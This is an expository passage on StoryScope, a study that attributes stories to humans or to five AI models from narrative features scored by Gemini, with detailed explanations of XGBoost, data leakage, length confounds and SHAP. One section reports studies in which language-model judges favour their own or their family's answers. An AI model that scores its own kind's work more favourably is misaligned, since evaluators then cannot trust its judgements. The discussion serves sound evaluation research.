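Using a model to answer questions of this kind has some earlier support. In *Using Large Language Models for Understanding Narrative Discourse*, Piper and Bagga (2024) found that GPT-4 and tuned open models agreed reasonably well with human annotators when labeling time, setting and perspective in passages from 18 genres.

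For StoryScope, Gemini 3 Flash read the full text of each story and answered the questions one dimension at a time. In a trial on 12 stories, a single request covering every dimension returned answers to only 68.4% of the questions, with the most answers missing from later dimensions. Separate requests raised this to 95.4%. Scoring the whole collection cost about $1,600, or less than three cents a story.

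The team ran Gemini on its low reasoning setting. In a small comparison with the full setting, this lowered detection performance by 0.45% but raised attribution performance by 11.61%. More reasoning evidently did not make the scores better at telling models apart, and the size of the change shows how much attribution depends on how the scorer works.

To test whether Gemini gave consistent answers, the team repeated 60 scoring tasks five times each. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several sets of answers after allowing for chance, was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. This test did not check whether the answers were correct.

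For that, two people answered 240 items on 12 stories, and the team compared their answers with Gemini's using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.91 for one annotator and 0.77 for the other, a mean of 0.84. The two annotators agreed with each other less, at 0.74. These figures are high, but the mean of 0.84 came from an average raw agreement of 85.8%, which implies a chance agreement of only about 11%. Two people guessing at a yes-or-no question would agree about half the time, so 85.8% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.72. The calculation probably pooled answers to many different questions, which makes chance agreement look rarer than it is on any one of them.

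Payam's larger check was much less favourable. He recoded 14 questions, two from each of seven dimensions, and compared his answers with StoryScope's on 200 stories. Exact agreement averaged 49% and varied greatly by question.

| Question | Exact agreement |
|---|---|
| First, second or third person | 85.5% |
| Single clear climax | 79.5% |
| Overall chronological structure | 60.5% |
| Degree of closure at the end | 34.5% |
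| How explicit the causal links are | 29.0% |
| Whether the protagonist initiates or reacts | 28.5% |
| How much information the story withholds | 27.6% |
| Types of relationship present | 2.5% |

The last figure is low because the question allows several answers and both scorers' full sets had to match. The average overlap (shared answers divided by all answers that either scorer chose) was 0.40.

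Hamilton and colleagues label each aspect of narrative by whether it has one correct answer. Point of view does, but causality and suspense depend on the reader. Payam and Gemini disagreed most on these reader-dependent kinds of question, so some of their disagreement is between reasonable readings. Payam's answers are also imperfect evidence, because he was the only annotator, started from labels drafted with AI help and did not keep the original coding sheets. Even so, changing the scorer from Gemini to Payam halved the convergence index, from 0.38 to 0.19, on a sample of 40 prompts and these 14 questions.

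A classifier can use scores that a human reader would dispute, as long as they differ consistently between models. But explaining its result to a reader requires scores the reader would agree with. For example, if the classifier identifies a model by its reactive protagonists, that tells a reader something about the model's fiction only if the reader would also find those protagonists reactive.

### Models that score their own family

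Models from two of the candidate families did much of this work. GPT-5.1 proposed the questions, GPT-5.4 rated their dependence on style, and Gemini 3 Flash scored every story, including more than 10,000 that it had written itself. Russell and colleagues removed source names from everything they gave to a model. This prevents a model from reacting to a name, for example by scoring a story as formulaic because it is labeled "AI", but the model could still treat familiar writing differently.

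Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested whether language models favour their own answers to medical questions. Eight models answered 620 questions from clinicians, then ranked all the answers without knowing which model had written each one. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight favoured their own, by 1.22 places on average. When the researchers revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the bias shrank by only about 0.09 places, so the names were not the cause.

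The bias also extends to other models in the same family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four open model families, with no judge scoring its own output. Each family's judge gave its own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges gave them. One likely reason is familiarity, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although this does not prove that predictability caused it. *Play Favorites (2025)* found the bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hardly at all in older Claude models, while Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers.

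A model can favour familiar text without being able to name its author. In *Know Thyself? (2025)*, models had to say which of ten models had written a passage, and their accuracy was close to chance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models (2026)* summarises other results, in which some models recognised their own writing more often than chance and others did not.

These bias studies all concern judgements of quality, whereas StoryScope's questions are descriptive. Favouritism is therefore less likely to affect Gemini's answers, such as whether a story is in first or third person. The risk is greater for questions on a five-point scale, such as how dense the sensory description is. If Gemini treats the density of its own prose as normal, it may give its own stories middling scores and rate other models' stories too high or too low.

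That would not necessarily make attribution less accurate. It could even help, because the classifier could learn to recognise Gemini's stories by the way Gemini scores them. The explanation would then describe how Gemini scores stories rather than how it writes them. However, the classifier confused Gemini's stories with DeepSeek's more often than any other pair, so any such signal must be weak.

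Blinding also fails when the scorer recognizes the story. The human set includes classics such as *Heart of Darkness* and *The Call of Cthulhu*, which a model may have nearly memorized. Gemini 3 Flash's own versions shared an unusual 13-word sequence with the human original in 1.17% of cases, the highest rate among the five models. Leaving out the prompts with the most overlap barely changed the results, so famous stories do not explain StoryScope's accuracy.

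The stage at which GPT-5.1 proposed questions had better protection, because GPT-5.1 compared outlines rather than prose. However, it may still have omitted a question about a habit it shares with GPT-5.4.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CraftAlign*, provide some evidence that the scores are not specific to Gemini. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model from a family outside the candidate list, to predict Gemini's answers from the text of a story. A classifier that used the predicted answers reached a macro-F1 of 69% on the six sources, so another family's model can learn the scoring rules well enough to keep most of the information. But the model would also have learned any bias in Gemini's answers. An independent test would need scorers from several outside families and many more human answers. Ansari and colleagues recommend mixed panels of this kind for medical evaluation. Copyright also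 prevents the StoryScope team from releasing the human stories, so anyone who wants to score them again has to find the texts first.

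## Training the classifier and reading its accuracy

Gemini's answers about a story are mostly words, such as *third person* or *protagonist's choice*, but a classifier needs numbers. For questions whose answers have no natural order, Russell and colleagues used *one-hot encoding*, which gives each possible answer its own column and puts a 1 in the column for the chosen answer and a 0 in the others. Numbering the answers instead would imply a false order, with second person between first and third. For questions that allow several answers, several columns can hold a 1. Ordered answers, such as ratings from 1 to 5, stay in a single column. The 257 narrative questions become 958 columns, and the full set of 304 questions becomes 1,108.

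### How boosted trees choose among six sources

StoryScope's classifier is a set of boosted decision trees built with XGBoost, an open-source program. Each tree puts a story through a series of yes-or-no tests on the story's columns, such as whether its rating for event escalation is below 3, until the story reaches an end point, or leaf. If a value is missing, the program sends the story down whichever branch worked better in training. Each leaf holds a number, and the prediction is the sum of the numbers a story collects from all the trees (Chen and Guestrin, *XGBoost*, 2016).

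The program keeps six running scores for each story, one for each possible author. By default, XGBoost adds a separate tree for each class, here each author, in every round of training (XGBoost, 2026). Russell and colleagues trained for 500 rounds, which under this default makes 3,000 trees, 500 for each author.

A formula called softmax turns the six scores into probabilities:

p(source) = e^(score of that source) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all six sources

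Suppose a story ends with scores of 2.0 for Claude, 1.0 for Gemini, 0.8 for DeepSeek, 0.5 for Kimi, 0 for GPT and −1.0 for a human author. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72, 2.23, 1.65, 1.00 and 0.37, which add up to 15.35. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 48%, 18%, 14%, 11%, 7% and 2%. The classifier outputs "Claude" because it has the highest probability, although the estimated chance that this is wrong is 52%.

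Each new tree corrects the errors that the earlier trees left. For the Claude trees, a story's error is the current probability of Claude, minus 1 if Claude wrote the story. Chen and Guestrin's formula sets the number in a leaf from the errors of the training stories that land there:

leaf value = −G ÷ (H + λ)

G is the sum of the errors, H is the sum of p × (1 − p) over the same stories, and λ is a penalty that keeps the value small when a leaf holds few stories.

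For example, if training starts with 180 stories, 30 from each source, and every probability at 1/6, each Claude story has an error of −5/6 in the Claude tree and every other story has an error of 1/6. If the escalation test sends 30 stories to one leaf, 24 of them Claude's, and the remaining 150 to another, then in the first leaf G is 24 × (−5/6) + 6 × (1/6) = −19 and H is 30 × (5/36) = 4.17. With λ at 1, StoryScope's setting, the value of that leaf is 19 ÷ 5.17 = 3.68. In the other leaf, G is 19, H is 20.83 and the value is −0.87.

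The program shrinks these values before adding them so that no single tree has too much influence. With a shrinkage factor of 0.1, the Claude scores of the 30 stories rise by 0.37 and those of the other 150 fall by 0.09. The six stories wrongly grouped with Claude's now have Claude probabilities that are too high. Because their errors have grown, they count more when the program builds the next Claude tree.

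The penalty shrinks the values of small leaves the most. A leaf with a single Claude story would get a value of 6.00 with no penalty and 0.73 with λ = 1.

To choose a test, the program compares the possible splits by how much each reduces the errors:

gain = ½ × [G_L² ÷ (H_L + λ) + G_R² ÷ (H_R + λ) − G² ÷ (H + λ)] − γ

L and R are the two branches, and γ is a fixed penalty for adding a leaf. With γ at zero, the escalation test has a gain of 43.2. A test that sent equal numbers from every source down each branch would have a gain of zero. The program repeats the search within each branch. StoryScope's trees go up to seven tests deep, so each can have up to 128 leaves. Depth lets a tree combine habits, such as low escalation and an epilogue, but it also prevents anyone from reading the finished classifier directly, even though every input column has a plain meaning.

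Using separate trees for each class can make the result harder to explain, because a tree for one class can pick up a chance pattern among that class's examples. XGBoost can also build shared trees, whose leaves hold one number per class. Its developers compared the two approaches on artificial data with added columns of pure noise, measuring how much of the total gain came from tests on those columns. At the highest noise level, the noise columns' share of the gain was more than twice as large with separate trees as with shared trees. StoryScope has 958 narrative columns, so its trees may rely on some of them only because of chance patterns.

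### Keeping a prompt's stories together

The test set stands in for manuscripts that the classifier was not trained on. The six stories written to one StoryScope prompt share named characters, a setting and a central situation. If Claude's version of the Temperance Brennan story were in the training set and GPT's version in the test set, the classifier would be tested on a premise from its training data. A classifier that counts words could identify the prompt from the name *Brennan* alone.

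If stories from the same prompt appeared in both the training and test sets, the score could rise or fall. Each prompt has exactly one story from each source, so a classifier that recognised the prompt might assign the test story to a source it had already seen for that prompt, which would always be wrong. In principle, it could also find the right source by elimination. Either way, the score would partly measure memory of the premise, and a publisher with a new manuscript needs to know how well the classifier does without it.

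Related items that share a label clearly inflate the score. *Sample grouping*, a lesson from the French computing research institute Inria, trains a program to read 1,797 digits handwritten by 13 people. Accuracy is 96.8% when the digits are shuffled at random and 92.9% when each person's digits are all in either the training set or the test set. The error rate more than doubles when the program can't learn the test writers' handwriting in advance.

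The same problem arises when researchers cut long texts into pieces. *CHiPS* (2026), a study of authorship in Romanian texts, assigns whole texts to the training, validation or test set before cutting them up. It chooses all its settings using the training and validation texts, and uses the test set once. Russell and colleagues also chose their settings on a separate group of validation prompts.

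Some links between the training and test sets remain after grouping by prompt. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) argues that tests meant to use only unseen topics often include topics close to the training ones, which makes a system look more robust than it is. Payam found 690 StoryScope prompts with a very close match elsewhere in the collection, so some test stories probably resemble training stories from another prompt. An author with several stories in Books3 could also appear in both sets, which might raise the score for human stories a little but would matter less for telling the five models apart.

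### StoryScope's six-way results

The test set has 1,377 prompts and 8,262 stories. Because each source supplies the same number of stories, accuracy and macro-F1 are almost identical.

| What the classifier received | Number of features | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Core narrative features | 30 | 46.5% |
| Core and fingerprint features | 101 | 63.4% |
| Style features | 39 | 60.4% |
| All narrative features | 257 | 68.4% |
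| Narrative and style features | 304 | 77.3% |
| Weighted counts of words and word pairs | 5,000 | 99.5% |
| Counted measures of style | 144 | 99.6% |
| Opening of the raw text (ModernBERT) | – | 99.8% |

The narrative classifier gets about 2,600 of the 8,262 stories wrong. ModernBERT, a neural network that Russell and colleagues trained on the text itself, gets about 17 wrong.

The 30 core features do poorly because the team chose them to separate human from AI stories and required them to have similar values across all five models. They therefore help little in telling Claude from Kimi. Adding the fingerprint features, which the team chose because each distinguishes a single source, raises the score by 16.8 points.

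Narrative features scored 8.0 points higher than style features. The team drew many new samples of prompts from the test set, with repeats, and measured the gap in each. It lay between 6.7 and 9.2 points in 95% of the samples, so the lead is unlikely to be due to which stories were in the test set. But there were 257 narrative questions and only 39 about style. The best single narrative dimension, characters, scored 46.0% on its own, so style may be more informative per question.

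The classifier identifies some sources far better than others.

| Source | F1, narrative features | F1, narrative and style features |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Claude | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| GPT | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Gemini | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Kimi | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The classifier's F1 score for Kimi is 0.55, so a Kimi label is weak evidence about who wrote any one manuscript. If precision and recall are about equal, about 45 of every 100 stories that the classifier attributes to Kimi come from another source. A "human" label is much more reliable. The most common error on human stories was attributing them to Kimi, which happened to 46 of 1,377.

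Most errors confuse one model with another. The largest confusion is between Gemini and DeepSeek, with 222 stories misattributed in one direction and 207 in the other. If the classifier treated those two models as one, with its other predictions unchanged, accuracy would rise by about five points, to 73.6%. According to Russell and colleagues, Kimi is hard to identify because it is at the generic centre of the AI stories, with few habits of its own. Style features help most in identifying Claude and Kimi, by about 12 points each.

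### Why classifiers that read the text score higher

Most of the gap between 68% and 99% seems to come from limiting the evidence to storytelling choices and from the way StoryScope measures them. The need for an explanation that people can understand accounts for only part of it, because the 144 counted measures of style are understandable too. These measures include sentence, word and paragraph lengths, the rates of 100 function words, punctuation rates and readability scores. They go into the same kind of boosted trees as the narrative features, so the trees don't explain the narrative classifier's lower accuracy.

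The classifier's accuracy depends heavily on how style is measured. It reaches 60.4% using Gemini's answers to 39 questions about a story's style, and 99.6% using a program's counts of 144 aspects of the text. The comparison is rough because the two sets of features differ in content. But a rate counted over 5,000 words can reveal a small, steady difference between two models, while a rating from 1 to 5 loses that difference to rounding and adds the scorer's own inconsistency. The narrative questions have the same limitation, and the shared prompts also fix part of every plot.

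Part of the score on raw text may come from clues unrelated to writing. An ordinary held-out test cannot reveal such a shortcut, because the shortcut is in both the training and test data (*When Benchmarks Mislead*, 2026). In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) found an example in three collections of scientific abstracts. The human abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, about every 76 characters in the two collections measured, while the models' abstracts were mostly in long unbroken lines. In one collection, every human abstract contained a double space but only 2.0% of the machine abstracts did, so checking for a double space separated the two with 99% accuracy.

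On those three collections, a simple classifier reached a macro-F1 between 0.951 and 0.997 using 27 measurements that ignored which words the texts contained. After Voznyuk and Grabovoy standardised the spacing, line breaks, quotation marks and dashes, it scored between 0.73 and 0.75. RoBERTa, trained on the raw abstracts, scored at least 0.995 on test texts from the same collections but 0.333 on four collections without the flaw, the score a classifier gets by giving the same answer every time.

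Some classifiers could not use line breaks and repeated spaces as a clue because their tokenizers, which cut text into units, discard them. DeBERTa's tokenizer does this, and DeBERTa scored 0.711 on a collection where RoBERTa scored 0.997. A difference between two classifiers on the same test can therefore come from what their tokenizers preserve.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy also devised a test for trained classifiers. They rewrapped machine-written abstracts in two ways, with human-style line breaks and with machine-style ones, without changing any words. The human-style breaks lowered a public detector's "machine" score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.20 to 0.27 more than the machine-style breaks did.

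StoryScope takes its human stories from a collection of published books and its AI stories directly from the models, so similar traces could help a raw-text classifier separate human from AI stories. These traces are less likely to explain how a classifier tells Claude from GPT, since every model's stories were collected in the same way. A model's own layout, such as titles or section breaks, could still identify it, but a publisher's typesetting would remove that clue.

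The word-count result suggests that layout is not essential. Common TF-IDF software ignores spacing by default, as Voznyuk and Grabovoy note. If Russell and colleagues kept that default, their 99.5% came from words and word pairs. The result also fits Sun and colleagues' earlier finding that most chatbots can still be identified from shuffled words without punctuation.

### Story length as a possible shortcut

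On average, stories by DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi are about half as long as those by Claude, GPT and the human authors. These three models are also the hardest for the narrative classifier to identify.

Story length could help identify the model more than the average lengths suggest. Every prompt specified a length, and Claude came within 10% of it in 38.4% of its stories, compared with 9.6% for GPT. GPT's stories were only 409 words too long on average, but the typical miss was 40.2% of the requested length, so long and short misses largely cancelled out. GPT probably tends towards a particular length whatever the prompt specifies, which would make a very short story unlikely to be GPT's.

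Russell and colleagues checked how story length affected detection. A classifier given only the word count scored 55.9%. They then chose 1,377 AI stories whose lengths matched those of the 1,377 human test stories, with medians of 4,951 and 4,973 words, and reran the classifiers without retraining them. The narrative classifier scored 93.2% before and after the matching. On the short, medium and long thirds of the matched stories, it scored 91.6%, 94.3% and 93.7%.

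This is good evidence that length does not explain how the classifier distinguishes human stories from AI stories. The check did not cover the six-way task. Matching AI stories to human lengths also favours longer AI stories, so the matched set presumably contained more stories from Claude and GPT than from the three models that write shorter stories.

A classifier trained on raw text can score well without using the text's length. ModernBERT read at most the first 512 tokens of each story, roughly 400 words, and still scored 99.8%. Nearly all the stories are longer than that, so it could not have measured their length. An opening may contain more clues than the rest of a text, though. In Sun and colleagues' study of chatbot answers, the first token alone gave about 50% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing among five models. Accuracy levelled off after about 256 tokens.

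Classifiers also remain accurate in experiments that control text length. When Sun and colleagues told four open models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five model families the same prompts, aimed for texts of 90 to 220 words, and dropped every prompt for which any family's text failed their filter. Four neural classifiers trained on these texts were right at least 99.5% of the time on subjects and model versions included in training, but were much less accurate on newer versions.

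The narrative classifier may still be using story length, because Gemini read each story to the end before answering questions about it. Gemini's answers about minor characters, places and subplots could reflect length even though none of the questions was about word count. Some of the pattern in the errors fits this idea. If length perfectly separated the three short-writing models from the other three sources, a classifier with no other information would be right a third of the time, twice the rate for guessing.

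Story length cannot explain all of the classifier's accuracy. Human authors, Claude and GPT write stories of similar average length, yet the classifier identifies these three sources best. The averages for DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi are within about 330 words of each other, and the classifier still identifies them more often than length alone would plausibly allow. Length probably helps somewhat to separate the first three sources from the other three but does little to separate the sources within each group. This is an inference from the averages, and nobody has tested it.

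A classifier that relies on length can fail badly on other texts, because AI texts are longer than human texts in some collections and shorter in others. In StoryScope, the human stories are longer than the AI stories, with median lengths of 4,973 and 3,355 words in the test set. In collections of questions and answers, the AI texts are usually longer. The survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) warns that detectors trained on such answers without length control tend to mistake longer human texts for machine text.

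Researchers can remove length as a cue in several ways. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) pairs each human answer with a machine answer whose word count is within 20% of it. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), a study of Korean text, matches punctuation to the human texts and then randomly drops texts until the length distributions are similar, which leaves unequal numbers in each class. A comparable test of StoryScope's six sources would need equal numbers of stories from each source in every length band. Long stories from DeepSeek and Gemini are scarce, so the matched test set would be much smaller than 8,262 stories. Training a six-way classifier on word counts alone would need no matching and would show how much of the 68.4% could come from length.

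## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

StoryScope's classifier adds up numbers from thousands of trees, so nobody can tell from the trees why it attributed a particular story to Claude. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, explains the classifier's score for a single text. It takes the difference between that score and the average score over many texts, and gives each feature a share of the difference.

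### Sharing a joint gain

The method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley considered how a group of players should divide what they earn together when each player's contribution depends on who else takes part. His answer was to imagine the players joining one at a time, note how much the total changes when each one arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. In SHAP the players are the features and the total is the classifier's score:

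φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i.
- M is the number of features.
- S is a set of features that does not include i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the score the classifier would be expected to give if it had only the features in S, and v(S ∪ {i}) is the score with feature i added.
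- The sign ! means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1.

The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. With two features, it is ½ for the empty set and ½ for the set containing only the other feature.

Russell and colleagues found that events escalate less in Claude's stories than in any other source's, and that Claude favours epilogues. Suppose a much simplified classifier uses only these two features, and a story has both. In this invented example, the score for Claude is 0 with neither feature known, 2.0 with only the flat escalation known, 1.0 with only the epilogue known, and 2.6 with both known.

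| Order in which the features join | Added by flat escalation | Added by the epilogue |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation, then epilogue | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Epilogue, then escalation | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 1.8 | 0.8 |

If the scores of the other five sources stay at 0, the softmax formula gives Claude a probability of 1 ÷ 6, or 0.17, before the classifier has either feature, and 13.46 ÷ 18.46, or 0.73, once it has both.

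The two habits together add 0.4 less than the sum of what each adds alone, because they partly overlap as evidence for Claude. Shapley's formula subtracts 0.2 from each habit's contribution. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) show how to report this overlap separately, as SHAP interaction values. Here the main effects would be 2.0 and 1.0, with an interaction value of −0.2 for each habit.

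### What the formula guarantees

The SHAP values for a text always add up to its score minus the average score, here 2.6 − 0. A feature that the classifier does not use gets a value of zero if the analyst uses the interventional definition of an unknown feature (explained below). Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that has both of these properties, gives equal values to players who contribute equally, and gives each player in the sum of two games the sum of that player's values in the separate games.

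The average matters as much as the text's own score. In a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results, the interventional SHAP value is

φᵢ = weight of feature i × (its value in this text − its average value)

Suppose the weight on em dashes is 0.2 and the average text has 4 per 1,000 words. A text with 10 per 1,000 words gets a SHAP value of 0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2 for em dashes. A text with 4 gets zero, even though the classifier uses the feature. The values also depend on which texts the average includes. If it includes only stories written by AI, a habit common to all AI models gets a small SHAP value.

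Lundberg and Lee stress another property, consistency. If a classifier changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same regardless of the other features, that feature's SHAP value must not fall. An older method for trees lacks this property. It follows the path a text takes through the tree and credits each change in the average score to the feature tested at that point, so it uses only one of the possible orders of the features.

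Lundberg, Erion and Lee illustrate the failure with two small trees that score a patient's risk of illness. In the first tree, the risk is 80 for a patient with both fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. The average is 20 if the four possible combinations are equally common. The tree tests for fever first, so for a patient with both symptoms the path method credits 20 points to fever and 40 to the cough. SHAP credits 30 to each. The second tree gives the same scores plus 10 points whenever the patient has a cough, and it tests for the cough first. The cough now matters more, but its credit under the path method falls from 40 to 25, while its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35.

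The researchers also showed the first tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The equal split was the most common answer.

### A separate set of values for each source

Every feature has a SHAP value for each of the classifier's six scores, so a story with 958 narrative columns has 5,748 SHAP values. An epilogue might add 0.8 to Claude's score and 0.1 to GPT's, and subtract 0.3 from Kimi's.

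These values are in score units, not probabilities. A SHAP value of 0.8 for the epilogue adds 0.8 to Claude's score, not 80 percentage points to its probability, and how much the probability changes depends on the other scores. An analyst can also apply Shapley's formula directly to the probabilities. In the worked example, that gives flat escalation 0.40 and the epilogue 0.16, which add up to the rise in probability from 0.17 to 0.73. But the fast method for trees described below relies on adding up the trees' outputs, which are scores, not probabilities.

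One source's SHAP values can also be misleading on their own, because its probability depends on all six scores. Suppose the two habits had raised Kimi's score to 2.6 too. Claude's SHAP values would still be 1.8 and 0.8, but its probability would be 0.44 instead of 0.73. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) makes this objection to treating each class separately, and proposes a version of Shapley's formula that divides up the whole set of probabilities at once.

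A simpler remedy is to subtract a feature's SHAP value for GPT from its value for Claude. The difference is the feature's contribution to the gap between the two scores, which answers the question "why Claude and not GPT?" This requires keeping the SHAP values for each source separate. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026), a study of a different kind of classifier, warns that summing absolute values over the classes discards the direction in which a feature pushed each class's score.

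### Computing the values for thousands of trees

Shapley's formula needs a score for every possible set of features. With 958 columns, the number of sets has 289 digits. General-purpose methods therefore score only a sample of the sets, so their results vary from run to run. TreeSHAP, the algorithm that Lundberg, Erion and Lee published in 2018, avoids sampling by using the structure of the trees.

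A tree can produce a score even when some features are unknown. When a split tests a known feature, the algorithm follows the branch that matches the story's value. When a split tests an unknown feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the share of training stories that went each way.

The escalation test in the earlier training example added 0.37 to Claude's score for 30 stories and subtracted 0.09 for the other 150. If escalation is unknown, the expected score is (30 × 0.37 − 150 × 0.09) ÷ 180, or −0.01. A story that reaches the first leaf therefore gets a SHAP value of 0.38 from this tree, and one that reaches the second gets −0.08.

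TreeSHAP goes down each tree once and handles all the sets of features together. At each branch it records what proportion of the sets would lead there. It keeps separate records for sets of different sizes, because the weight in Shapley's formula depends on size. When it reaches a leaf, it uses these records to credit every feature tested on the way down. It repeats this for each tree and adds up the results, which is valid because a feature's SHAP value for a sum of trees is the sum of its SHAP values for each tree.

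Tree SHAP's running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree and D the maximum depth. For 3,000 trees with 128 leaves and a depth of seven, that product is about 19 million. The direct method's running time grows with T × L × 2^M, where M is the number of features. Lundberg, Erion and Lee used Tree SHAP to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth ten in 0.08 seconds.

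*Explainable AI for Trees*, by Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), compares TreeSHAP with methods that work on any model. On a dataset of 10,745 visits by kidney patients, the general methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce low-noise values. TreeSHAP's values have no sampling noise. Later algorithms are faster. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), for example, reports running 15 to 30 times as fast as the standard SHAP software on five text-classification datasets. Speed matters because profiling a language model's habits requires SHAP values for thousands of stories.

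### What it means for a feature to be unknown

The value v(S) depends on what the analyst puts in place of the features outside S. There are two main definitions.

- **Interventional:** keep the known features as they are and fill in the others from randomly chosen texts, ignoring any link between the known features and the rest.
- **Conditional** (also called observational): fill in the others only from texts that match this one on the known features.

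The definitions give the same answer if the features are independent, but different answers if they overlap. Suppose two features always appear together, in half of all texts, and the classifier uses only the first, adding 2 to the score when it is present. The average score is 1, and a text with both features scores 2.

| Features known | Expected score, interventional | Expected score, conditional |
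|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| The feature that the classifier uses | 2 | 2 |
| The feature that it does not use | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Under the interventional definition, the feature that the classifier uses has a SHAP value of 1 and its twin has a value of 0. Under the conditional definition, both have a value of 0.5, because knowing the twin's value also tells you the value of the feature that the classifier uses.

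Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use an example of this kind in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue that only the interventional answer is right. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, so the way to measure an input's effect is to change that input and leave the others alone. Changing the unused twin would never change the score. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it by assuming that features are independent, which amounts to using the interventional one. Janzing and his co-authors consider the approximation better than the definition.

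Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the two definitions depends on the purpose, and they test each definition on a task that suits it. They disagree with critics who think having two definitions is a fatal problem for the whole approach.

In the first test, a classifier predicted which borrowers would default on a loan. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the conditional ranking, because the conditional ranking credited features that the classifier barely used.

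In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group, and used SHAP values to look for the 40. The conditional ranking found more of them because it also credited genes that the model had left out in favour of a correlated one.

The conditional definition can credit a feature that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit when they included it in the explanation because it is correlated with the other features. This is useful for checking whether a model relies indirectly on something its developers meant to exclude, but it is misleading as a description of how the model works.

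A publisher who wants to know why a classifier attributed a text to Claude needs the interventional values, but a scholar who wants to know how Claude tells stories may prefer conditional ones, because StoryScope's questions overlap. For example, one question covers how often the story jumps in time, and another covers how heavily it relies on flashbacks and flashforwards. If the classifier's trees use only one of these, the interventional values make the other habit look irrelevant. The overlap is large. When Russell and colleagues removed all the questions in any one narrative dimension and retrained the classifier, its six-way macro-F1 fell by at most 3.1 points.

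The interventional definition also has a weakness, because filling in features at random can create impossible texts, such as a story with heavy flashbacks and no jumps in time. The classifier was never trained on such stories, so its score for one means little.

### When the shape of the tree changes the answer

The TreeSHAP procedure described above, which weights branches by the number of training stories, is called *path-dependent* TreeSHAP. It follows neither definition exactly, and its values can depend on the order of the tests in a tree.

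Suppose that out of 100 stories, 40 have flat escalation, 30 have an epilogue and 20 have both. A tree gives Claude a score of 2 if a story has both features and 0 otherwise, so the average score is 0.4. The tree makes the same predictions whether it tests escalation or the epilogue first, but the order changes the SHAP values for a story with both features.

| Method | Flat escalation | Epilogue |
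|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, escalation tested first | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Path-dependent, epilogue tested first | 0.43 | 1.17 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.63 | 0.97 |

Every row adds up to 1.6, so checking the total would not reveal the problem. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) built two such trees that make identical predictions, but the method ranks a different feature first for each tree on a sizeable part of the data. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives a pair in which the same feature gets a positive value from one tree and a negative value from the other.

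An interventional version of TreeSHAP avoids this by filling in unknown features from a *background set*, a sample of real texts. Its values are exact for that set, but the set only approximates the full collection. The random error shrinks as the set grows. Filom and colleagues report that the SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 texts. For six-way attribution, the sample should include all six sources.

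The path-dependent version was the default in 2019, and the interventional version was the default by 2023. Two studies that report "SHAP values" from the same kind of trees may therefore have computed different quantities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two versions give different results whenever features are correlated.

### Questions that take up several columns

SHAP gives each one-hot column, and so each possible answer to a question, its own value. A column can have a nonzero SHAP value even when it holds a 0. If epilogues raise the classifier's score for Claude, a story without one usually gets a negative value for the epilogue column.

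Most analysts get a single value for the whole question by adding up the values of its columns. They should keep the signs, because columns with values of 0.3 and −0.1 together contributed 0.2, while adding their absolute values would give 0.4.

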